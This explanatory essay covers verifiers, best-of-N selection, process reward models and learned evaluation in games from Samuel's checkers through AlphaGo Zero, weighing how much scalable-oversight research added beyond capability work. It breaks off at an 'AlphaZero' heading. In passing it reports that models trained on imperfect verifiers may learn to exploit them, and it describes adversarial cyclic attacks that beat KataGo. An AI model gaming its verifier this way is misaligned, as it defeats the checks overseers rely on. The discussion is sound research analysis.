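# Verifiers, reranking and self-improvement built for capability, and what they imply about the counterfactual effect of oversight research

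## Generators, verifiers and the question of who needed whom

In machine learning, a verifier is anything that judges a candidate answer from another program. It can be exact, like an answer key, or a trained model that outputs a score. Researchers have built verifiers to win board games, parse sentences, write working programs, prove theorems and solve maths problems. This work is capability-motivated, meaning that its stated purpose is better performance on a task. In oversight-motivated work, researchers want verifiers so that they can supervise AI systems or align them, which means getting them to do what people intend.

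Capability and oversight researchers have ended up with much the same tools. If capability researchers were building verifiers, rerankers and self-training loops anyway, how much did oversight research add, and how much did it only speed up? The difference between what happened and what would have happened without a piece of work is usually called its counterfactual impact. People who credit oversight research with safer training methods and people who blame it for speeding up AI both assume that it made a difference. If someone else would have built the same thing six months later, oversight research deserves less of both the credit and the blame.

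### One kennel, five dogs

A school math problem is enough to introduce generators and verifiers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) prints this one next to its models' attempts. A kennel keeps three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs. A Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a Bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, so together they eat 21 a day and 147 a week.

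The generator is the model or program that proposes solutions. One of the team's models, with 6 billion parameters, multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and answered 49. A model with 175 billion parameters fed one dog of each breed and answered 56. When the team drew many solutions from models of the same two sizes and let a verifier pick, both came out with 147. (The team says that it cherry-picked its printed examples slightly, for diversity.)

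A generator of this kind contains a policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible next action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. After "the Shepherds eat 3 × 5 =", a good policy puts nearly all its probability on 15.

An outcome label marks a solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. Here it marks 147 right and 49 and 56 wrong. These labels are easy to produce, because a computer can compare answers with a key, but they miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Suppose a solution adds the 5 kilograms to the 2 Bulldogs to get 7, multiplies by 3 to get 21, and multiplies by 7 days to get 147. The outcome label marks this solution right, even though adding kilograms to dogs makes no sense. The method works only because the number of Shepherds and the Bulldog's ration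 both happen to be 3.

A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, scores each reasoning step and would ideally catch the error at the first line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one from human labels on individual steps and multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution. A solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.81. If one step drops to 0.1, the solution's score falls to about 0.09.

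A value function is a learned estimate of how likely a position or partial solution is to end in success. It is easy to confuse with a step-level verifier, since both can score an unfinished solution. The kennel example shows the difference. After "5 + 2 = 7", a value function could correctly give a high score, because this route does lead to 147, while a step-level verifier should give a low one. In a paper about school arithmetic, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict, after every token, whether the final answer would be right. They noted that it can be viewed as a token-level value function, a term already used for game-playing programs.

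### Picking an answer and training a model

A verifier has two quite different uses, one of which is to choose among outputs at run time. Reranking means producing several candidates and using a second score to choose among them. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the system samples N candidates and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Reranking does not change the generator.

A verifier's judgements can be used to train the generator. In one method, called bootstrapping, the generator is trained to imitate the solutions that pass. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score serves as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Lightman and colleagues describe using verifiers both to train a generator and to select among its solutions, but their experiments covered only selection. They held the generator fixed and measured how often the verifier's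 top choice was correct.

A verifier's mistake does more harm in training than at run time. If a run-time verifier accepts the kilograms-plus-dogs solution, the user still gets the right answer, 147. If that solution goes into the training data, the generator is trained on a method that would fail if the kennel had four Shepherds instead of three. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. They cite the safety literature for this point, but a developer who cared only about benchmark scores would have the same reason to worry.

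### The arithmetic of selection

If samples are independent and each is right with probability p, at least one of N samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A poor generator that solves the kennel problem one time in twenty (p = 0.05) produces at least one right answer about 40% of the time in ten samples and 99.4% of the time in a hundred.

This is a surprisingly large gain with no improvement in the generator, and it gives anyone who wants higher scores a motive to build verifiers. But the gain is only in the chance that at least one of the sampled answers is right. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples. A sample picked at random is still right 5% of the time.

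An exact checker turns coverage into accuracy. An imperfect one doesn't, quite. Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, which sounds excellent. Out of 100 samples at p = 0.05, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. The verifier accepts 4.5 of the right ones and 0.95 of the wrong ones on average, so the accepted pool is 4.5 / 5.45, or about 83%, right. In general, if a verifier accepts a fraction a of right samples and a fraction b of wrong ones, the share of accepted samples that are right is

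ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

This expression does not depend on N, the number of samples. Drawing a million samples makes it nearly certain that at least one passes, but a sample that passes still has only an 83% chance of being right. About one in six examples in a training set built from accepted samples is therefore wrong.

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that 100 samples include a right one | Accepted pool right, if 1% of wrong samples pass | Accepted pool right, if 5% of wrong samples pass |
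| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 83% | 49% |
| 1% | 63% | 48% | 15% |

(All rows assume that the verifier accepts 90% of right samples.)

In the bottom row, the same verifier does much worse on harder problems because there are many more wrong samples for it to let through. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests to judge whether solutions were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A generated solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

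The rate of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent. The paper's explanation is that easy tasks pass within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. When a false positive was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. These results come from coding tasks with human-written tests, and the best number depends heavily on the harm assumed. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic and should hold wherever wrong answers sometimes pass.

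Ranking is slightly different because best-of-N never rejects the whole batch, but it has a similar gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or learned reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods failed to select a correct answer for more than half of the problems.

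Newer work has not closed the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) examined 186 problems that a model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. For 79.03% of them, at least one of sixteen samples was correct. Yet on the full set of 441 hard problems, one selection method recovered only 12.54% of the difference between majority voting and full coverage. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most domains lack a sound verifier, such as a test suite, proof assistant or answer key, so the accuracy users get depends on selection.

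A gap of 57 percentage points between what a model can produce and what it delivers is a strong incentive to build better verifiers, whether or not anyone is worried about losing control of AI. With an incentive this large, capability researchers would very likely have tried to build them at some point, though they might not have built the same verifiers at the same time.

### What oversight researchers wanted

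Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 posed the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand," a definition later papers often quote. A teacher can check the kennel sum at a glance, but nobody can check a long proof or a large program that way, and constant human checking is expensive even where it is possible. A learned verifier can extend a few careful human judgements to many outputs, and a step-level verifier also divides a long argument into pieces small enough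 for a person to inspect. Hence *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as a form of scalable oversight alongside debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

How much the field can claim depends on where one draws its boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, which are also the favourite test beds of capability research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Stroebl and colleagues, meanwhile, observe that developers of many leading reasoning models build their training data by filtering samples through verifiers. If verifier-filtered training counts as oversight, then oversight is everywhere, and if only protocols such as debate count,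 it may not have left the laboratory. (Companies publish little about production systems, so the missing documentation is weak evidence of absence.)

### Reading motive from the record

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but a paper's stated purpose, its citations and the remit of the team that wrote it are on record.

Some papers state whether their purpose is safety or capability, though such statements are easy to make, and authors adjust them to suit reviewers and fashion. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), which estimates a system's performance from experts who each know only part of a subject, includes the sentence "Our work is motivated by AI safety". It also acknowledges that others could repurpose oversight techniques for harm. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, introduced their verifiers with the words "To increase performance".

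*Let's Verify Step by Step* is hard to classify as either capability or alignment research. Its abstract describes training more reliable models and reports results on MATH, but a later section, "Alignment Impact", argues that supervising steps is inherently safer than rewarding outcomes. OpenAI announced the work in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which first reported a new state of the art in maths and then cited "an important alignment benefit".

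In a talk that July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said he worked on a team called MathGen, which was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. He mentioned alignment only near the end. This suggests that the work was motivated by capability, but his audience had come for the mathematics, and Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. The team's goal is only partial evidence of the paper's purpose, since a paper can have authors from several teams.

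Citations are harder to arrange for show, and they distinguish the two OpenAI papers fairly well. The 2021 paper cites no alignment work, while the 2023 paper cites several alignment papers, including an argument from the research group Ought for supervising "process, not outcomes". The omission in 2021 doesn't prove ignorance, though, because the paper shares at least four authors (Kosaraju, Hilton, Nakano and Hesse) with WebGPT, a paper from the same year on answering questions with the help of human feedback. These four knew the alignment literature but had no need to cite it in a paper on school arithmetic.

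Even when the signs agree and a team's motive is clear, two easily confused questions remain. The first is whether the team knew of the other work when it did its own (independence), and the second is who got there first (priority). Cobbe and colleagues had a capability motive and apparently worked independently of Shen and colleagues, whose similar system they described as concurrent. They were not the first to rank a language model's samples, since they named a 2020 project that ranked computer-written stories by human preference. Lightman and colleagues had mixed motives and were neither first nor independent, since they acknowledged following a 2022 comparison of step and outcome supervision by Uesato and colleagues.

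The counterfactual impact of oversight research depends on which team came first and whether it influenced the other, not on either team's motives. If a capability team took its method from an oversight paper, that is evidence that oversight research mattered. An oversight team that arrived second and influenced no one added little to what capability researchers could build. An oversight team that came first may have brought the result forward only by the months another team would have needed to reach it, so statistics on multiple discovery, where separate teams reach the same result unaware of each other, are also relevant.

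## Learned position evaluation in board games, from Samuel's checkers to AlphaGo

Trained verifiers are much older than language models. By 1959 a checkers program was adjusting how it scored positions. Learned scoring brought backgammon programs to master level in the 1990s and helped a Go program beat a professional in 2015.

Game programs need to score positions because they cannot search to the end of the game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put the number of move sequences at about b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of the game. For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, giving more than 10^123 sequences. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, giving about 10^360.

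A program can shrink the search tree in two ways. A policy cuts the tree's breadth by picking out a few plausible moves in each position. An evaluation function cuts its depth by letting the program stop some way ahead and score each position there (a leaf of the tree) in place of the unknown result.

### Backing up a score

Game programmers count search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. Suppose a program searches two plies, its own move and the opponent's reply. It has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the six resulting positions from the program's point of view.

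| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Backed-up score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | −4 | −4 |
| B | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +9 | −6 | −6 |

A sensible opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. That makes A worth −4 and B worth +1, so the program should play B, even though A could lead to +9. This procedure is called minimax. Alpha-beta pruning is a shortcut for it. If the program has already found that B is worth +1 and then finds the −4 under A, it can skip A's other reply, because A is already worse than B.

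Suppose the evaluation function misses a trap and scores the −6 as +3. Move C then backs up to +3 and beats B, so the program plays C and falls into the trap. An error of the same size on the +9, scoring it as +18, would not change the program's choice. A program can therefore lose games even if its evaluation function is accurate on average, if the function's few large errors fall on leaves that decide the move.

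### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel worked on machine learning for games in his spare time and ran his checkers program on an IBM 704. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. The learned evaluator could therefore become better than its author's judgement.

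The evaluation function was a weighted sum of board features:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on one property, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is its weight. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program chose which 16 to use at any time and set their weights.

Samuel's checkers program got its training signal from its own search. At each turn it compared the score it had saved for the position at its previous move with the score backed up from looking ahead in the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. He treated the backed-up score as the better estimate because it rests on positions further into the game. A positive delta therefore meant that the earlier score had been too low and that features that had pushed it up needed more weight, while a negative delta meant they needed less. The program kept a running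 correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and derived the weights from these correlations instead of applying each correction directly. With perfect weights, scoring a position would be as good as searching to the end of the game.

Samuel noted in a footnote that the program could have met this scheme's training target with a score that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, because such a score always agrees with itself. He prevented this by setting the weight of the piece-advantage term by hand and not letting the program change it. That term also defined the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play increasingly good "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces.

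In self-play, one copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while a second copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and learning was erratic. Bad play by the opponent often led to wrong adjustments, because a blunder raises the backed-up score even if the earlier evaluation was sound. Among other changes, Samuel made the program respond more cautiously when the backed-up score exceeded the earlier evaluation, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. As Samuel acknowledged, the two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from updating during some of the second.

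Samuel's stated aim was to save people the labour of spelling out every method in detail, by having computers learn from experience. He refused to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings.

Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported training on records of master play, using a library of about 250,000 positions. For each position, the program scored every legal move. It counted the moves that it rated below the master's choice (L) and those that it rated equal or higher (H), and measured agreement as

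C = (L − H) / (L + H).

The weighted sum levelled off at C = 0.26, rating about 63% of the alternatives below the master's move. Samuel then tried "signature tables", which store a separate value for each combination of several features, so that the worth of one feature can depend on the others. These reached 0.48, or 74% of the alternatives. Samuel was thus training a scorer on people's choices among alternatives 53 years before the project on ranking stories by human preference that Cobbe and colleagues cited. This shows that the idea was available without any interest in alignment, though not that anyone borrowed it from him.

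Samuel also relied heavily on pruning. With about eight legal moves per position and an ideal move order, alpha-beta pruning let the program look about ten plies ahead in five minutes, while a full search would have taken over 1,000 hours. Even so, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail in 1965 against the version that used the weighted sum. He drew a fifth game, played hurriedly over the board.

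### Temporal differences and TD-Gammon

Samuel used later estimates to correct earlier ones, which is the core of what researchers now call temporal-difference learning. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results on such methods and listed evaluation functions for search as one of their uses. He stressed that the training examples come from the ordinary sequence of events, with no need for a teacher.

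Backgammon was a good test because search helps so little there. The dice can fall in 21 distinct ways, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so every ply multiplies the tree by several hundred. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing itself. After each move, training changed the network's weights by

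w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t.

The weights at step t are w(t), and Y(t) is the network's estimate of the outcome from the position at that step. The bracketed term is the temporal difference, the change from one estimate to the next. The learning rate α is a small constant that sets the size of the correction. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0 the correction affects only the latest estimate, and at 1 it also affects all earlier ones at full strength.

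In a simplified version, Y is one side's chance of winning, though the real network had four outputs, for a normal or a double win by either side. If the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.45 after a move, the difference is −0.15, and the update lowers the estimate for the position before the move. With λ = 0.7, the position one step earlier gets a correction with 0.7 of the weight, and the position before that 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces the next estimate, so the bracket becomes z minus the last estimate. This ties all the estimates to winning and losing, whereas Samuel had used a hand-set count of pieces for that purpose.

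The network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. Its first games sometimes ran to thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. The best network given only the raw board trained for 200,000 games and became about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, the resulting network, TD-Gammon, was stronger than every earlier backgammon program.

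| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players, including Bill Robertie | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |

These are small samples in a game with dice, and Tesauro noted that play against people rarely yields more than a few dozen games. The later change in how experts played is better evidence. For 30 years they had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which exposes a piece in the hope of gaining a strong point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it and won tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared. The analysis alone would have been circular, because TD-Gammon also played out the test games, but the tournament results came from people.

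TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and a master often has to choose between moves that differ by much less. Tesauro argued that the candidate positions in any one decision are similar, since they are all one move from the same starting point, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and the error cancels when they are compared. Likewise, a verifier used for reranking can choose well even if its scores are badly off, as long as they are off by the same amount for every candidate.

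TD-Gammon had far surpassed other programs, but Tesauro wrote that this "was not why it was developed"; its purpose was to explore new ideas in reinforcement learning.

### AlphaGo

Strong Go programs took longer to develop, and many researchers thought Go positions too complex for any evaluation function. Go programmers instead used rollouts, which play a position to the end with quickly computed moves for both sides. The average result of many rollouts serves as the position's value. Silver and colleagues credit rollouts with superhuman play in backgammon, citing Tesauro and Galperin's *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996). In Go, rollouts alone produced only weak amateur play.

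Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, made rollouts much more effective by spending them on promising moves. In AlphaGo's version, each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value of the simulations through that move, P is the probability that the policy gives it, and N is its number of visits. Suppose the policy gives one move 40% and another 5%. After nine visits to the first and none to the second, the first move's bonus has fallen to 0.40 / 10 = 0.04, below the second move's 0.05. If their averages are equal, the search now tries the second. When a simulation reaches a leaf, the program evaluates the leaf and updates the averages for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

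AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions. It predicted their moves 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning in self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet the original was the better generator of moves for the search. The team suggested that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value function, which served as the verifier, worked better when it was learned from the copy's games than from the original's.

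That value function was a second network, trained to predict the winner of games that the stronger policy played against itself. AlphaGo scored each leaf by mixing this prediction, v, with the result z of one fast rollout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

This λ is a mixing constant, unrelated to Tesauro's λ, and the team set it to 0.5. If the network gives a leaf +0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the leaf's combined value is −0.3.

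The value network was first trained on complete human games, with every position labelled with the game's final result. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same label, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on games it had not seen. The 29.4 million positions in the human data came from only 160,000 games, so they provided only 160,000 separate results.

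The team fixed this overfitting by generating more than 30 million self-play games and training on one position from each. In every game, the imitation policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the stronger policy finished the game. The training set included only the position just after the random move. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on the test data. The new games were also played by programs instead of humans, so the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is not all due to sampling one position per game. The gap between training and test error nearly disappeared, which is clearer evidence that the network had stopped memorising.

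The team ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo, on one machine at five seconds a move, to measure what each part contributed. The results are on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Policy network and search, leaves scored by value network | 2177 |
| Policy network and search, leaves scored by rollouts | 2416 |
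| Policy network and search, leaves scored by both | 2890 |

The full version of AlphaGo beat the rollout-only version in 95% of games and the value-network-only version in 99%. The two scores complement each other because the value network approximates the result of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact result of weak play. A program could be good without the value network, but even the version that used it without rollouts was strong enough to beat the best commercial rival, Crazy Stone, which was rated 1929.

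The comparison between the top and bottom rows is more relevant to verifiers in general. Both rows use the same policy network, so search and evaluation added 1,373 points with no improvement in the generator. Best-of-N improves maths answers in a similar way, though on a smaller scale and with a simpler method. Capability researchers had measured this gain in Go by January 2016.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of the five informal ones. Silver and colleagues wrote that the result met one of the field's "grand challenges" and gave hope that similar methods would reach human level in other hard domains. AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, trained on the results of their own search, and the theorem prover GPT-f later used a value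 function to guide its search for proofs.

None of the game researchers gave supervision of AI as a reason for their work, and Samuel, Sutton and Tesauro published long before scalable oversight had a name, so the idea of a learned evaluator did not come from oversight research. But these researchers also avoided the hardest part of oversight, because the rules of a game determine who won and a computer can generate unlimited results. A supervisor who can't tell whether an AI system's work is good lacks the outcome z that the update needs. Samuel noted that many economically important problems lack definite rules, and Tesauro that applications such as financial trading may lose the advantage of full simulation.

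### Where learned evaluation breaks

Search tends to select moves that the evaluation function overrates. Suppose that twenty moves are equally good and the function scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring move will be overrated by about 1.9 on average, and with 200 moves by about 2.7. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this bias by averaging over many leaves, and AlphaGo's rollouts helped because their errors differed from the network's. Errors cancel, as Tesauro described, when the function overrates every candidate by a similar amount. If it misjudges a feature that only one candidate has, the error doesn't cancel and can determine which move is chosen.

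Search also reaches positions that the training data never covered, because look-ahead explores a great many positions, including ones no master would allow. Samuel's signature tables still had empty entries after 100,000 positions from master games, though he took some comfort in thinking that combinations missing from training would also be rare in play. The program played erratically until it had learned from a fairly large amount of data. Samuel filled the gaps by estimating from neighbouring entries, and called one of these methods "a very dangerous form of extrapolation".

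Self-play has a similar problem, since a program that plays only itself may see a narrow range of positions. Tesauro thought that dice had protected TD-Gammon by forcing variety. He warned that without such noise, a program could settle on a terrible strategy that looks consistent when it plays itself. Go has no dice, but the random move in each of AlphaGo's training games supplied some of that variety.

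These measures do not protect a program from an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The adversary's best-known method is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring that the adversary then captures. The attack still beat KataGo when KataGo ran up to ten million search visits per move. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

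It is surprising that a search of ten million visits did not expose the trap. A likely reason is that the evaluation function misjudges the ring at nearly every leaf where it appears. Averaging evaluations that share the same error does not remove it, so more search helps only if some lines run far enough to reach the capture. The win by hand against other programs suggests that the weakness is not limited to one network, though programs trained by similar methods may well share their faults.

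KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. This is a documented case of research on breaking an evaluator changing how a capability project trained its program, whatever the attackers' motives were. The added positions did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adversary with further training won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that adversary too, but a different cyclic adversary then won 56% of games against a May 2024 version searching 65,536 visits per move.

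Both win rates are lower than the original attack achieved against an undefended KataGo, so the training probably made attacks harder to find. The drop from 65% to 56% is weak evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different adversaries and different versions of KataGo. The new attacks arranged the stones inside the ring differently, a change that barely affects correct play and that a person can handle easily. KataGo had apparently learned to answer the attacks in its training data without learning a general rule that would have covered new ones.

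## Training a player on the results of its own search

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui chose its moves by search, but its policy network never learned from what the search found. If a similar position came up in the next game, the program had to repeat the work. In 2017 two teams published a way to train the network on the results of the search. Search improves on the network's choices, the network trains to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), a paper on the board game Hex, gave this loop its usual name, expert iteration. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the other version, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind.

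### One turn of the loop

1. The current network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position.
2. Monte Carlo tree search runs a fixed number of simulations from that position, using the network's probabilities to decide where to look.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and the loop starts again with the changed network.

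Suppose that a position has three legal moves and that the search runs 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used in training.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits in the search | Training target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 320 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 1,120 | 70% |
| C | 20% | 160 | 10% |

After enough training on positions like this one, the network ranks B first without any search. The next search starts from that better guess, so it can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after B.

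### When search has nothing to teach

Expert iteration works only while search plays better than the network alone. If the search returned the network's own move probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the training target would equal the prediction and the policy would stop changing. If the search gave most of its visits to a losing move, training would make the network worse, and the next search would start from a worse policy.

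Search usually has an advantage because, as Samuel explained, it scores positions further into the game, but those scores have to be good enough. Trudeau (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, points out that AlphaZero, the program that carried the loop over to chess, needs accurate value estimates for the positions in its search tree, and that their accuracy depends on which positions the program encountered in training.

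AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so its first value estimates were noise. It could still learn from the results of its games, because even random play produces a winner. The network probably learned to judge positions near the end of the game first, which made search useful a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

Game results also correct some bad searches. If the value function overrates a losing move, the program plays it, loses, and trains the value function on that result. But the program also plays the other side, so this correction fails if it never finds the refutation. KataGo, which learned from self-play with search, probably missed the cyclic attack for this reason.

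The loop can also rule out a good move too early. If the network gives a move almost no probability, the search hardly visits it, and the low visit count then becomes the training target. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities for the next move, weighting the network's probabilities 75% and the noise 25%.

They also tested new networks before letting them generate training games. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the current best, both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

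Both players in this test used search, so it couldn't show whether search still beat the raw network. In a separate tournament, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The program had five seconds a move in the tournament and about 0.4 seconds in training, so the gap in training was presumably smaller, but search was very likely still well ahead.

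### Hex and Go

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Anthony, Tian and Barber called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Guo and colleagues had trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari video games in 2014, but their search stayed fixed and didn't use the network. In expert iteration, the search uses the network, so it improves as the network does.

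| | Expert Iteration | AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game | Hex | Go |
| Submission | To the NIPS conference, May 2017 | To *Nature*, 7 April 2017 |
| First public version | 23 May 2017 | 18 October 2017 |
| Human games in training | None | None |
| What the policy imitates | Share of search visits per move | Share of search visits per move |
| Main result | Beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

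The Hex team also found that the loop trained a better network than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no search to imitate. Training the network to copy how the search divided its visits among moves worked better than training it to copy only the move the search chose, perhaps because the visit counts also carry information about the second-best move. A NIPS reviewer counted this choice of imitation target as one of the paper's two contributions.

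AlphaGo Zero used one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. Training minimised the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The result z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so if v was 0.1 and the player won, this term is 0.9², or 0.81. In the second term, π(a) is the search's probability for move a and p(a) is the network's. For the three moves in the example above, this term is about 1.14 before training and would fall to about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. It can't reach zero in this example because the search divided its visits among several moves. The third term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights θ, multiplied by a small constant c, 0.0001, to discourage overfitting.

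After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

The 100–0 score overstates the loop's contribution, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the team trained different designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, the team kept the design fixed and trained a second network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

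The raw network is better evidence that the imitation worked. It picks its most probable move without looking ahead, yet it came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui using search and 176 graphics processors. Training had given the network most of the playing strength of that large search.

The dates suggest independent invention. *Nature* received the DeepMind paper more than six weeks before the Hex paper became public. DeepMind had the method even earlier, since AlphaGo Master, which played its online matches in January 2017, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, though it started from human games. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind had already trained the value network on repeated rounds of AlphaGo's games against itself.

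The AlphaGo Zero paper cites Guo and colleagues and a line of work going back to 2003, in which researchers trained a policy to pick whichever move did best in rollouts, but it does not cite Anthony, Tian and Barber's work on Hex. Their first version, from May, could not have cited AlphaGo Zero. Their final version describes AlphaGo Zero as an independently developed form of expert iteration, and notes that the first version came out after AlphaGo Zero was submitted but before it was published. They therefore published first, though DeepMind very probably had a working system before they did.

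### AlphaZero

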